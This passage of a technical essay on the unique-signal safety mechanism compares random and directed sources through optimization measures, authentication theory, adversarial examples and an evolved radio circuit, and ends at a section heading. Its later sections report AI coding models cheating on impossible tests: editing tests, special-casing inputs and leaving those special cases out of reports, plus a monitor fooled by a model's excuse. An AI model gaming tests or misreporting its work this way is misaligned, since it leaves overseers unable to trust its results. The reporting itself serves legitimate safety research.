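Cooper stresses that this estimate is illustrative, and it assumes that the fault exists. It also covers two patterns checked together, 48 events in all, for which the same arithmetic with random inputs gives only about 5 chances in 10 million over a month. Cooper's figure of 1 seems to rest on the more pessimistic assumption that a one-bit indicator could easily read "correct". The mechanism is sound, but its danger depends heavily on the length of the pattern and the speed of the check.

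The check must store some form of the pattern to return a one-bit verdict, while the random inputs contain no knowledge of it. Cooper recommends returning as many bits as there are events, so that the operator's end can make the comparison. Returning all 48 bits lowers the estimated risk to between 2 in a million and 1 in 7,000.

Spray and Cooper point to an even simpler kind of selection in switches that allow repeated tries. During a long run of random patterns, a fault might cut off all further input as soon as the correct pattern enables the switch. The switch would then stay enabled, because no later incorrect pattern could undo the effect of the correct one. Stopping after the first success is enough to turn a series of random tries into a search. Engineers have deliberately built similar logic to improve reliability.

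### Optimization measured in bits

*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposes a way to measure this kind of selection without first deciding whether there is a mind behind it. The method ranks possible outcomes by preference and divides the number of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved by the number of all outcomes. The optimization power in bits is the base-two logarithm of the reciprocal of that fraction. Only one of the 1,024 sequences opens the ten-step lock, so opening it scores log2 1,024 = 10 bits. If any of four sequences would open it, the score would be 8 bits.

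This puts the improbability of an accident and the achievement of a thief on the same scale. Yudkowsky adds that a result which would be very improbable without optimization is strong evidence that an optimizer produced it. Any particular sequence of 30 coin tosses is also improbable, so he requires that assuming a goal make the overall description of events shorter, even after counting the words needed to state the goal. A unique signal avoids this problem because engineers set the target in advance.

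Among other objections, readers commenting on *Measuring Optimization Power* argued that one must compare how probable a result is without an optimizer to how probable it is with one. If every plausible optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would produce it only once in 1,024 times.

Another objection was that the measure leaves out the number of tries. It gives 10 bits to the thief who needed 512 tries, the one who needed six, the one with a copy, and even a stuck wire that happened to match. A third commenter imagined telling a fool the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The fool would then have far more optimization power than Einstein, without having become any smarter. This would be a serious defect in a measure of intelligence, but Yudkowsky does not equate optimization power with intelligence. It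 matters less to a safety engineer, because a stronglink opens for anyone who has the pattern, regardless of intelligence.

In *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, dr s (2023) argues that a single observed bit can unlock arbitrarily many bits of optimization. A thief might have two recordings of a lock's opening sequence and know that one of them is right. One bit is enough to identify the right one, whether the lock has ten steps or a thousand. The recordings supply the rest of the information, so counting only what the thief observed at the last moment would badly understate the danger.

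*Optimization Amplifies* (Garrabrant, 2018) describes what selection does to small probabilities, whereas Yudkowsky scores the outcome. A number drawn at random from the standard bell curve has a chance of a few in 100,000 of being greater than 4, but the largest of a very large number of draws will almost certainly exceed it. Garrabrant notes that this happens with any optimization, even without an adversary. The fault behind Cooper's indicator is an example, since it discards millions of sequences and keeps the one that works.

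Garrabrant's second example concerns small errors. If you draw ten numbers at random between 0 and 1 and keep the one furthest from 0.499, it will usually lie near 0 or near 1, with the two about equally likely. With an enormous number of draws, it will almost certainly lie near 1, because 1 is slightly further from 0.499 than 0 is. If the reference point is 0.501 instead, the result will almost certainly lie near 0. The 0.002 difference between the reference points hardly matters until selection is strong enough for it to decide the outcome.

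Spray and Cooper's margin for unnoticed weaknesses in a pattern is reasonable when the source has no tendency to find them. A source that searches for weaknesses will use the worst one it finds, so a margin based on accidents is a poor guide to that source's chance of success.

A score in bits also depends on a baseline, meaning the probabilities that would apply without any optimization. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) includes this baseline in its definition of an optimizer, which takes as inputs an amount of optimizing power, a target and a starting distribution over possible states of the world. With zero power, the starting distribution remains unchanged. As the power increases without limit, the expected value of the target approaches its maximum. For the ten-step lock, with all sequences equally likely at the start, the chance of the correct one would rise from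 1/1,024 toward 1. The analyst has to choose the starting distribution, and nothing in the optimizer determines it.

The score can vary greatly with the source chosen for comparison. If the ten-step pattern were all As, a match would score 10 bits against coin tosses and zero against a wire stuck on A. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post made a similar point using the task of writing ten million identical bits. Such outputs are a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, so the score is enormous, but a few lines of code can produce one. Yudkowsky replied that the task seems easy only to someone who already sees the short program, and would be very hard for someone trying sequences blindly. Sandia's engineers faced the same problem when they rejected patterns that coin tosses would rarely produce but a swinging wire easily could.

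It is also not always clear what to leave out of the baseline. In Cooper's example, if an analyst includes the indicator and the fault in the baseline, a match within a month is almost certain and scores close to zero bits. If the analyst instead leaves out the filter and considers a single random sequence, the same match scores 24 bits. To choose between these baselines, the analyst must already have decided which parts of the equipment do the selecting. It is therefore safer to record separately what a source knows, what feedback it gets and how many tries it has than to combine them into a single score.

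## What coding and authentication theory prove about noise and adversaries

Coding theory studies how to send messages over a line that corrupts part of them. Its theorems show that the damage a fixed number of errors can do depends heavily on what their source can see.

### Three ways to flip 30 percent of a message

Suppose a line carries a long string of As and Bs and flips 30 percent of them to the other letter. The sender can add redundancy to help the receiver recover the original message. The *capacity* of the line is the highest rate, in bits of message per transmitted symbol, at which the receiver can do this reliably.

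If the flips are random and independent, the capacity is 1 − H(p), where p is the fraction flipped and

H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p).

For p = 0.3, H(p) is about 0.88 and the capacity is about 0.12, so a long transmission can carry nearly 120 bits of message per 1,000 symbols.

If an adversary reads the whole transmission before choosing which 30 percent to flip, the capacity falls to zero. Each message has its own string of symbols, called a *codeword*. If two codewords differ in half of their places, the adversary can flip half of those places, a quarter of the string, to produce a string equally far from both. The receiver then cannot tell which codeword the sender meant.

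Very few codewords can all differ from one another in more than half of their places. *Upper Bounds on the Capacity of Binary Channels with Causal Adversaries* (2012) restates Plotkin's bound: if codewords of length n all differ from one another in at least d places, and d is more than n/2, there are at most 2d/(2d − n) of them. To survive any choice of 30 percent flips, codewords must differ in more than 60 percent of their places, and the formula then gives fewer than six. The sender can therefore choose among at most five messages, however long the string is.

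According to *On the Capacity of Memoryless Adversary* (2014), the capacity is still zero above 25 percent even if the adversary sees each symbol only as it is sent. The adversary can watch the start of a transmission and pick another message whose codeword begins the same way. Wherever the two codewords then differ, the adversary flips the symbol half the time. The receiver again cannot tell the two messages apart.

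The result is very different if the adversary knows every codeword the sender might use but not which one the sender has picked. *A characterization of the capacity of online (causal) binary channels* (2014) describes this case. Even if the adversary chooses the worst possible set of flips, the capacity is again 1 − H(p), the same as for random noise.

| What chooses the flips | Capacity at 30 percent flips |
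|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.12 |
| An adversary who knows the codewords but not which one is in use | 0.12 |
| An adversary who sees each symbol as it goes out | 0 |
| An adversary who sees the whole string first | 0 |

The result for blind adversaries comes from research on "arbitrarily varying channels", lines whose behavior can change from symbol to symbol in unknown ways. Imre Csiszár and Prakash Narayan did much of this work in the 1980s. Guruswami and Smith (2010), in *Optimal Rate Code Constructions for Computationally Simple Channels*, gave the first codes that reach this rate with efficient encoding and decoding. Roughly, the sender shuffles the symbols in a fresh random order and hides a description of the shuffle in the transmission. Flips chosen in advance then affect the message much as random noise would.

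This is a rigorous version of the idea, suggested by the ten-step lock, that a source with structure but no information is no worse than noise. A stuck wire sends the same signal every time, but it had the same 1/1,024 chance of opening that lock as random button presses.

However, the theorem needs a hidden random choice. The lock's owner tossed coins to choose the pattern, and Guruswami and Smith's sender chooses a random shuffle. A unique signal has only one codeword, which is fixed and unclassified, so anyone who knows the codebook also knows the codeword. No random choice protects the signal against a regular source that happens to suit it either, so that protection has to come from Sandia's balancing rules.

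### Checksums and keyed tags

The danger for a weapon is a false message that looks genuine. Authentication theory covers this problem, while the channel theorems cover genuine messages that are damaged in transit.

The simplest defense is a *checksum*, a short value that the sender computes from the message by a public rule. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the two values differ. A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so a random jumble passes about once in 65,536 times. But a sender who knows the rule can compute the right checksum for any message. A longer checksum makes noise less likely to pass but doesn't hinder this sender. The designers of an early wireless security standard overlooked this distinction.

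A public encoding rule can catch tampering if the sender mixes fresh random symbols into each encoded message and the tamperer can't see them. Any alteration will then almost certainly leave the message inconsistent. *Explicit Capacity-achieving Codes for Worst-Case Additive Errors* (2009), an earlier paper by Guruswami and Smith, cites codes of this kind that Ronald Cramer and colleagues published in 2008. But someone who can replace the whole message can avoid detection by encoding a new one with the same public rule.

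To stop an adversary, the sender and receiver need a shared secret. In a *keyed authentication code*, the sender attaches a tag that depends on the message and a secret key, and the receiver uses the same key to check the tag.

Encryption alone does not prevent forgery. Suppose a sender encrypts the message A A A A A by flipping some of its symbols to B according to a random, single-use key. An eavesdropper without the key learns nothing about the message. But a forger who guesses that the message was A A A A A can flip the second, third and fifth symbols of the encrypted version without knowing the key, and the receiver will decrypt the result as A B B A B.

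### Simmons's bound

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, developed a general theory of authentication in the 1980s. One problem that motivated it was verifying a nuclear test ban, which required a seismic sensor on another country's territory to send readings that the host could read but not forge. Cooper thanks Simmons, among others, for discussions that contributed to the mathematics of the unique signal.

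Simmons proved that a forger's best chance of success is at least 2^-I, where I is the number of bits of information that a genuine message carries about the secret key.

Suppose, for example, that there are 1,024 equally likely keys and each valid message fits exactly 64 of them. Anyone who sees a genuine message can rule out all but 64 keys, and so gains log2(1,024/64) = 4 bits of information about the key. If a forger who has seen no genuine message sends one of these messages, the receiver will accept it when the real key is among the 64 that fit. The probability of that is 64/1,024, or 2^-4.

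A message is harder to forge when it reveals more about the key. The receiver can recognize a genuine message only because it fits the key and would not fit most other keys, and an eavesdropper who sees the message can rule out the keys it does not fit.

If there is no key, I is zero and the bound is 2^0 = 1, so the best forger always succeeds. A fixed, public pattern of any length has no key, so a sender who knows the pattern can always forge it.

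A designer might instead draw 24 events at random and keep them secret, so that the pattern is the key. A forger who had never seen it would have a 2^-24 chance of guessing it in one try. But the first genuine use would reveal all 24 bits, and anyone who recorded it could then send the correct pattern.

In 1974, Edgar Gilbert, Jessie MacWilliams and Neil Sloane found the best protection that a given number of secret keys can provide against a forger. The forger may either send a false message before any genuine one or wait for a genuine message and replace it. If there are N equally likely keys, the better of these two attacks succeeds with a probability of at least 1/√N.

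The key's bits must be split between defending against the two attacks. If the key has k bits and a genuine message reveals I of them, a forger who acts before seeing that message has at least a 2^-I chance of success. A forger who waits to see it has k − I bits left to guess, and so at least a 2^-(k − I) chance. Revealing more bits helps against the first attack but hurts against the second, so the designer does best by revealing half. A 24-bit key therefore cannot keep the forger's best chance below 1 in 4,096, and getting it down to one in a million takes about 40 bits.

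### A tag that works once

A calculation with remainders reaches this limit. Let the message be a number m from 0 to 10, and let the key be two secret numbers a and b in the same range. The tag is the remainder when a × m + b is divided by 11. There are 121 possible keys, so the forger's chance cannot be lower than 1/√121, or 1/11.

If a = 3 and b = 7, the message 4 gives 3 × 4 + 7 = 19, and its tag is 8. A forger who sees this pair wants to send the message 5 instead. The tag for 5 equals the tag for 4 plus a (less 11 if the total goes over 10). The forger knows the 8 but has no information about a, because for every value of a, exactly one b fits the pair. All 11 tags are therefore equally likely, and a guess succeeds with probability 1/11.

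If the prime is just above a million instead of 11, the forger's chance of success falls just below one in a million. Walske's letter sets about the same limit for accidents, but this limit applies to someone who is trying to deceive the receiver, has studied the method and has unlimited computing power.

The protection disappears if the sender uses the key twice. Suppose the forger also sees message 6 with its tag, 3. Changing the message from 4 to 6 adds 2a to the tag, which goes from 8 to 3. Only a = 3 does this, so b must be 7. The forger can now tag any message correctly.

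A tag also doesn't stop someone from recording a genuine message and sending it again, because the recorded tag is correct. To recognize that a message is new, the receiver can discard each one-time key after use, check a serial number against the last one it accepted, or send the other side a random number that the reply must include. The first two methods require memory that lasts until the next message, and the third requires a two-way link. The unique signal uses none of these methods, since its correct sequence is the same every time.

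A valid tag shows that a message came from a holder of the key, but not that anyone authorized it. A program that holds the key to do its job can make a valid tag for an order that nobody gave.

### Ciphers that rely on hard problems

The one-time tag is *unconditionally* secure, meaning it is proved secure however powerful the forger's computer is. But it needs a new key for every message, and someone has to deliver and guard those keys. Most cryptography in use is only *computationally* secure. It uses one short key for many messages, and a powerful enough computer could in principle find that key, so the protection depends on the search taking far too long.

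Nobody has proved that breaking this kind of security must take so long. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Identify 'Master Problem' Underlying All Cryptography* (2022) explains that it requires *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Cryptographers have many candidates but have not proved that any of them is one-way. They rely on the candidates because nobody has broken them, which is weak evidence. In 1868 Lewis Carroll called the Vigenère cipher "unbreakable", five years after a German infantry officer had published a way to break it.

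Cooper also calls the scrambling of stored patterns "one-way", but in a weaker sense, because the scrambling only has to be hard to reverse by accident.

AI systems have recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known assumption about hard problems. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions with three terms each, and the hypothesis held that the worst-case time needed to solve it grows exponentially with n. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Computational Complexity*, reported in October that OpenAI had proved the hypothesis false. Anthropic published its own refutation. Aaronson (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exp(n/√log n).

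This does not break the ciphers in use. The square root of the logarithm grows so slowly that, for a million variables, the exponent is only about 3.7 times smaller than n. For the exponent to be ten times smaller than n, the problem would need about 10^43 variables. A search for a cipher's key can be written as a 3-SAT problem, but this requires thousands of variables. With 10,000 variables, and ignoring constants, the formula gives about e^3,300 steps, while trying every possible 128-bit key takes about e^89.

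The hypothesis was also never enough to make a cipher safe, because it implied only that some instances of 3-SAT are very hard, and a cipher needs a problem that is hard for almost every key. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* points out that the new algorithm still takes more than polynomial time, so it leaves open whether P equals NP. If P did equal NP, one-way functions could not exist.

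The refutation does weaken the argument that a problem must be hard because experts have failed to solve it for decades. Other AI results in 2026 affected cryptography more directly. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green discusses an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The attack still takes exponential time, but it roughly halves the bits of security. For a scheme meant to offer 128 bits, that would make forgery about 2^64 times easier. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and doubling the size of its keys could in theory repair it.

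In December, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in a joint statement that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They withheld their methods. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026), US agencies had not named the affected systems either.

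The companies' statement supported a call the National Security Agency had already made. On December 2, the agency urged operators of national security systems, which include military command and control and weapons equipment, to move to the new standards faster. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, it gave priority to firmware signatures and security functions built into hardware, because these may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. Weapons stay in service for decades, so a computational method chosen at the design stage has to withstand attacks not yet invented. The one-time tag does not have this problem, but its keys still have to stay secret.

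### Why Sandia does not encrypt the pattern

Under Sandia's rules, Cooper writes, nobody may encrypt the unique signal's whole pattern, protect it with an error-correcting code, reorder it or transform it in any way. This rules out the encryption and keyed tag that a security engineer might want to add. The order of the events protects the weapon in an accident, and any equipment that processes the whole order is another place where an accident could create that order.

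The redundancy used in error correction helps a genuine message survive noise, but it also makes noise more likely to be accepted as a genuine message. Suppose a device repaired any sequence of 24 events that had up to three errors. It would turn 1 + 24 + 276 + 2,024 = 2,325 different sequences into the correct pattern, raising the chance that coin tosses would open the stronglink from 6 in 100 million to about 1 in 7,200.

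A designer can choose a pattern that a stuck or swinging wire will not produce, but the encrypted version of that pattern might be all As. A stuck wire could then send all As, and the decrypting device would turn them into the correct pattern. If the key is random and the device is intact, this is as unlikely as matching the pattern by coin tosses. But a crash that damages the wire may also damage the device or the key, and then the key may no longer be random or independent of the input.

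Cooper's analysis of mixing shows how badly this could go. Suppose a device combines two sequences event by event, giving an A when the inputs agree and a B when they differ. If the inputs are independent and have probabilities P(a) and P(b) of being correct at a given event, the output is correct with probability

P(a) × P(b) + [1 − P(a)] × [1 − P(b)].

If each input is correct 60 percent of the time, the output is correct 52 percent of the time, so mixing removes most of the bias. But if both inputs are always wrong, the output is always right, because the errors cancel at every step. Sandia has still used such mixing where it had to combine two signals. Its engineers judged the risk insignificant because they knew of no accident that would make the errors cancel this way.

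Encrypting the whole pattern would also put all 24 events in one block, which a single fault could release. Spray and Cooper say that encryption "does not enhance" safety in accidents, but they allow it where security requires an encrypted link, provided the equipment encrypts each event independently in its own block. Error correction is acceptable on the same terms. A device may sort each damaged message into A or B, whichever it resembles more, because an accident can easily produce a single event anyway.

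This compromise gives up much of the protection encryption could offer. If the equipment encrypts every A the same way and every B the same way, only two different blocks ever cross the link. An eavesdropper can see their order, record them and replay them. Numbering the blocks is a standard defense against replay, but Spray and Cooper forbid any sign of an event's position because faulty equipment might use the numbers to sort events into the correct order. They allow only a single bit that changes with each new event, so the receiver can recognize an accidental repeat.

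A keyed tag on the whole sequence conflicts with the same rules. The receiving device would have to collect all 24 events and check the tag before passing them to the stronglink. It would therefore hold the kind of stored copy that Spray and Cooper forbid, and it would keep wrong sequences from jamming the stronglink.

A weapon can have both kinds of protection if they are separate. A device that checks a secret key can block a different part of the path to detonation, as coded locks on weapons do, while the unique signal travels to the stronglink one event at a time. An accident then still has to produce the pattern, and a source that knows the pattern also needs the key. The lock makes the "always" half of the problem harder, because a lost key or a failed lock can stop a genuine order.

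## Experiments that set random and directed sources against the same detector

In coding theory, an adversary can provably do far more damage than random noise on an idealized communication line. Experiments have measured a similar gap in image classifiers, which are programs that sort pictures into categories. A classifier receives an image as a long list of numbers, and slight changes to those numbers can make it label a cauliflower an artichoke. Researchers can choose the changes at random or calculate the most damaging ones, then compare how large each kind must be to change the label.

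### Random and directed changes to an image

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, calculated how much farther a random source must move an image than a directed one to change its category. The image can be pictured as a point, and the boundary between two categories as a flat wall some distance away. A directed source can move the point straight to the wall, while a step in a random direction runs mostly alongside it. If the image consists of d numbers, only about 1/√d of a random step's length counts toward reaching the wall, so the random source must travel about √d times as far.

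The large photographs in the experiments have around 150,000 numbers each, so √d is roughly 400. An image can therefore lie very close to the boundary and still withstand a lot of random noise, but it has almost no protection against a source that pushes it in the right direction.

Even a little freedom to search removes most of the protection. If the source can combine m randomly drawn directions in whatever way works best, the factor falls from √d to √(d/m). When m is 1 percent of d, the source needs a change only ten times as large as the smallest change that would work. In one demonstration, Fawzi and colleagues made a network mislabel an image by adding a change too faint to see, built entirely from scattered copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016".

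They checked the formula on four networks, using 1,000 images for each measurement. On average, the necessary change was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted size. The smallest m they tested was d/100, but a purely random source has a single direction (m = 1), for which the theorem gives looser limits. The theorem also requires a nearly flat boundary. Because the boundary's curvature is hard to measure directly, they plotted slices of it to support that assumption. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) later extended the result to other kinds of noise, including noise that affects only some of the numbers.

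Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the same geometry to predict directed errors from random ones. Their noise adds a random amount to each number in the image, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the boundary is flat and the classifier mislabels a fraction μ of the noisy copies, the nearest error lies at a distance of

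−σ × Φ^-1(μ),

where Φ^-1(μ) is the point on the standard bell curve that has a fraction μ of the area to its left.

Suppose σ is 0.1 and the classifier gets 99 percent of the noisy copies right. The nearest error is then 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23, from the original image. For a small image of 3,072 numbers, a typical noisy copy is 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5, from the original, which is more than 20 times as far.

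The formula also shows that a much lower error rate in noise would help little against a directed source. If engineers cut the rate ten-thousandfold, from 1 percent to the one in a million that Walske's letter set for accidents, the distance to the nearest error would only about double, from 0.23 to 0.48. That error would still be nearly 12 times closer than a typical noisy copy.

Real networks don't have perfectly flat boundaries, but for most test images Ford and colleagues found errors at about the predicted distance. One exception was a network for reading handwritten digits. Training it against directed attacks had made it better at withstanding small directed changes, but no better at withstanding noise.

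### Whether surviving noise predicts surviving a search

If both kinds of error have the same cause, training a classifier to withstand one should help against the other. Ford and colleagues found that it did in both directions, although training on noise helped only moderately against search. More recent work with weaker noise found a benefit in only one direction. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 classifiers trained by 13 methods on seven image datasets.

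The table shows the share of images that one network design labeled correctly after four kinds of training. The images are small photographs in ten categories. PGD and C&W are search methods that adjust an image step by step until the network mislabels it. The noise column counts only images that the network labels correctly without noise.

| Training | Unchanged images | Small random noise | PGD search | C&W search |
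|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| On random noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| On the worst samples of random noise | 89.9% | 98.7% | 33.5% | 0.0% |
| On directed attacks | 83.8% | 99.6% | 49.5% | 49.2% |

The network trained on random noise withstands that noise 99 percent of the time, but a directed search defeats it on almost every image. Training on directed attacks helps against both, though the network then makes more mistakes on unchanged images. It also helps more than training on noise does when the noise is stronger than any used in training. When Zhang and colleagues made the noise four times as large, the attack-trained network withstood it 95 percent of the time and the noise-trained network 70 percent.

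Testing the network in the third row only with PGD would suggest that it resists search on a third of the images, but C&W defeats it on all of them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) similarly found that language model defenses that hold against a fixed set of attacks fail once attackers adapt to them.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) offer one explanation for why noise so rarely causes these errors in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. A network often represents more concepts than it has independent directions to store them in, so the concepts overlap, and a change aimed at one also shifts others. In small artificial networks, they could calculate the most damaging change exactly. A search found nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, while random changes averaged 0.00.

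The attacks also worked on networks they weren't designed for. The success rate rose from 5 percent to 98 percent as the networks' internal arrangements became more alike. A source could therefore practice on its own similar detector and then need few tries, perhaps only one, against the real detector.

But noise can do nearly as much damage as a directed attack. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) reports tests of an AI model that controls a robot using camera images. Smooth Gaussian noise made the robot fail 48 percent of the time. A specially designed patch on the robot's arm made it fail every time, but so-called salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, reached 85 percent without any design. (A patch and noise across a whole image are hard to compare in size, so this is a looser comparison than the one between directions.)

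Routine processing can also cause more errors than the noise engineers planned for. In experiments by Ford and colleagues, a network correctly labeled 57 percent of very noisy images but only 10 percent of copies of such images in an ordinary compressed file format, although people could hardly see the difference. Training against directed attacks reduced accuracy on images with severely altered contrast from about 86 to 55 percent. Engineers who have tested a detector against directed attacks therefore still have to test it against accidental changes to its input.

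### A circuit that picked up a radio signal

A search can also exploit a physical effect that the designer left out of the model. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes the best-known example, which came from an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate.

Layzell connected ten transistors through a grid of electronic switches. A computer program generated many switch settings, scored each one in the real circuit, then kept and recombined the best. The target was an oscillation of 25,000 cycles per second without the capacitors that engineers normally use for timing. Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so settings also earned points for any strong output, even noise, to give the search something to build on.

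Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1 percent of the target. Some other circuits scored well but did not oscillate stably when examined. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, which stayed steady during each two-millisecond measurement. The circuit board's tracks and an open switch served as an aerial. The output voltage of one of these circuits rose when someone brought a hand close to it, which was consistent with this explanation.

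Other circuits depended on equipment that nobody considered part of the experiment. Some worked only while the oscilloscope measuring them was plugged in, because they used it as a path to ground. Others stopped working when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, despite heavy filtering of the power supply.

These results bear on the principle of isolation. To argue that a part is isolated, an engineer lists the ways energy or information could reach it and shows that each is blocked. On Layzell's circuit diagram, an open switch would have counted as a gap, and a soldering iron would not have appeared. The search kept whatever raised the score, without using the diagram, so a path nobody had listed was as useful as any other.

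An omission from the list is less serious when the source is an accident. A crash may happen to use an obscure path, but nothing steers it there. If a source tries many arrangements and keeps the ones that work, the likelihood of an accident using a given path is a poor guide to whether the source will find it. This selection can occur without a mind, as with Cooper's faulty indicator.

Simulation would not have revealed the radio, because a programmer has to decide in advance which outside influences a simulated circuit can respond to. Bird and Layzell consider this limitation practically impossible to overcome. When they simulated the evolved oscillators with all the stray electrical effects they expected, the simulated circuits did not oscillate. A simulated test of isolation therefore covers only the signal paths its designers thought of.

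The experiment does not show that a physical barrier around a weapon's critical parts would fail. The suspect circuits produced only 10 to 50 millivolts, and a metal enclosure would probably have kept the radio signals out. The search could also rewire the circuit and received a score each time it did. A source outside a sealed barrier can't rewire what is inside or receive scores unless someone gives it access.

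### Tests that no honest program can pass

The radio circuits scored well without doing what the experimenters wanted, and AI models that write software can do the same. Programmers usually test software by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with expected values. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave models tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions. A program that follows the instructions must fail the tests, so a model that passes has done something else, which they call cheating.

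ImpossibleBench adapts 103 self-contained programming problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 repairs to real software projects from SWE-bench. In the "one-off" version of each task, one expected value is wrong. For example, a test might require a program that recognizes prime numbers to reject 7. In the "conflicting" version, two tests require different results for the same input. The models' instructions were to leave the tests unchanged, and to stop and explain if they found a faulty one.

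On the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues also checked whether a program could pass the altered tests by accident. They tried the original correct repair and one that changed nothing, and removed any task that either could pass. This eliminated 8.8 percent of the one-off tasks and 3.4 percent of the conflicting ones. They could not run this check on the LiveCodeBench tasks, which came without standard solutions.

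GPT-5, then one of the leading models, cheated on 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9 percent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some models edited the tests despite the instruction. Others wrote programs that recognized the test input and returned the answer needed to pass, or that counted how many times a test had called them and changed their answer accordingly. One of GPT-5's programs returned an object that evaluated as equal to any text.

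Information mattered much more than the number of attempts. Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero, while allowing repeated submissions with feedback raised the average cheating rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks only from 33 to 38 percent. With the ten-step lock, too, a copy of the pattern helped more than any number of tries. Giving the models a way to stop and ask for human help reduced GPT-5's cheating rate on those SWE-bench tasks from 54 to 9 percent, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

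*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) excludes 54 of 348 one-off and 66 of 348 conflicting SWE-bench tasks because their altered test files were broken (for example, they would not compile). Including these tasks could have lowered the original rates, because a model cannot pass a broken test by writing a clever program, or raised them, because a model that repairs the test file may count as a cheat.

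Two studies from late 2026 tested newer models and got very different results. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave LiveCodeBench tasks to three Claude 5.5 models. Sonnet cheated on 39 of 90 one-off tasks (43 percent), Opus on 5 of 90 and Haiku on 2 of 60. None passed a conflicting task. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small tasks and ran each model 120 times across them. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 never cheated, while GPT-5.6 cheated in 86 percent of attempts, Qwen in 69 percent and DeepSeek in 65 percent.

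Sonnet 5.5's rate was 43 percent in one experiment and zero in the other, so neither figure is a fixed property of the model. Wording made a large difference in both. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying that the specification takes priority over the tests, seven models made a total of 280 further attempts without cheating. The original prompt had asked for a program that followed the specification, but had also said that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. Some of what they measured may therefore have been a choice between conflicting instructions, although GPT-5.6, Qwen and DeepSeek clearly reported the conflict in only 27 percent of their attempts.

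Sonnet originally cheated 22 times on the same 60 tasks, and Ghosh tested whether adding any of several sentences would change this. Sonnet cheated 6 times when told that the session was being recorded, and once when told not to write special cases for the tests. Ozer and Nti found no reliable effect from a notice that a human auditor would review every change, so warnings about monitoring cannot be relied on to work across models.

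These experiments show why passing a test can be weak evidence that a program does what its users asked for. Suppose a model writes 100 programs for a task, half of them correct, and correct programs always pass the tests. If incorrect programs pass only once in a thousand times, nearly every program that passes is correct. But if the model gets 43 percent of its incorrect programs past the same tests, as Sonnet did on the one-off tasks, about 22 incorrect programs pass along with the 50 correct ones, and only about 70 percent of the passing programs are correct.

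This calculation assumes that a model cheats as often on an ordinary task it has failed to solve as on an impossible one, which may not be true. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes what a model does when no honest solution exists from whether it takes shortcuts when one does, and the impossible tasks measure only the first.

A second check can recover some of the lost evidence. In Ghosh's experiment, another AI model that read the full record identified all 55 cheats, while fixed rules applied to a record outside the agent's control found 27. The cheating models also described their special cases every time someone asked for a final report, but Sonnet and Opus never volunteered them. On the more complex SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues' AI monitors caught only 42 to 65 percent of the cheats. One monitor accepted a model's explanation that its change preserved compatibility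 with older software, although the change contradicted the task.

### How these detectors differ from a lock

The detectors in these experiments are far more permissive than a stronglink, which accepts one sequence out of about 17 million and jams at the first wrong event. An image classifier will label a great many altered images as artichokes, and many different programs will pass a faulty test.

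Most of these experiments also allow many tries. An attack on a classifier typically takes dozens of small steps, with a calculation after each one to find which further change would help most. Zhong and colleagues allowed the models up to ten submissions, and Ghosh allowed three. This kind of search is impossible against a lock that permits only one try and gives no partial credit. The factor of 400 for images and the 76 percent for GPT-5 therefore cannot be converted into a probability that a goal-directed source would open a stronglink.

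The classifier experiments also vary both the source's goal and its information about the network. The random source uses no such information, while the directed source usually has a complete copy of the network, so the results don't show how much each factor contributes to the difference.

The hidden tests come closest to separating the two, because the models had the same task whether or not the tests were hidden, and they rarely cheated once they could not see the expected answers. Ghosh's records also contain cheats that required no search. In 16 of the 55 cases, the model read the required answer in a file it was allowed to open, then wrote a special case for it into the first version of the program, before running any test.

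## Case reports from wireless networks, industrial plants and AI agents

Outside the laboratory, people and AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) have repeatedly got past safeguards that engineers had designed to handle faults or mistakes. The cases below come from a wireless standard, two industrial plants and a series of AI tests in 2026. None involved a nuclear weapon. Case reports can show that a kind of failure happens and which assumption failed, but not how often it happens, because nobody counts the systems that were not breached and some break-ins never become known.

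### A checksum on a wireless network

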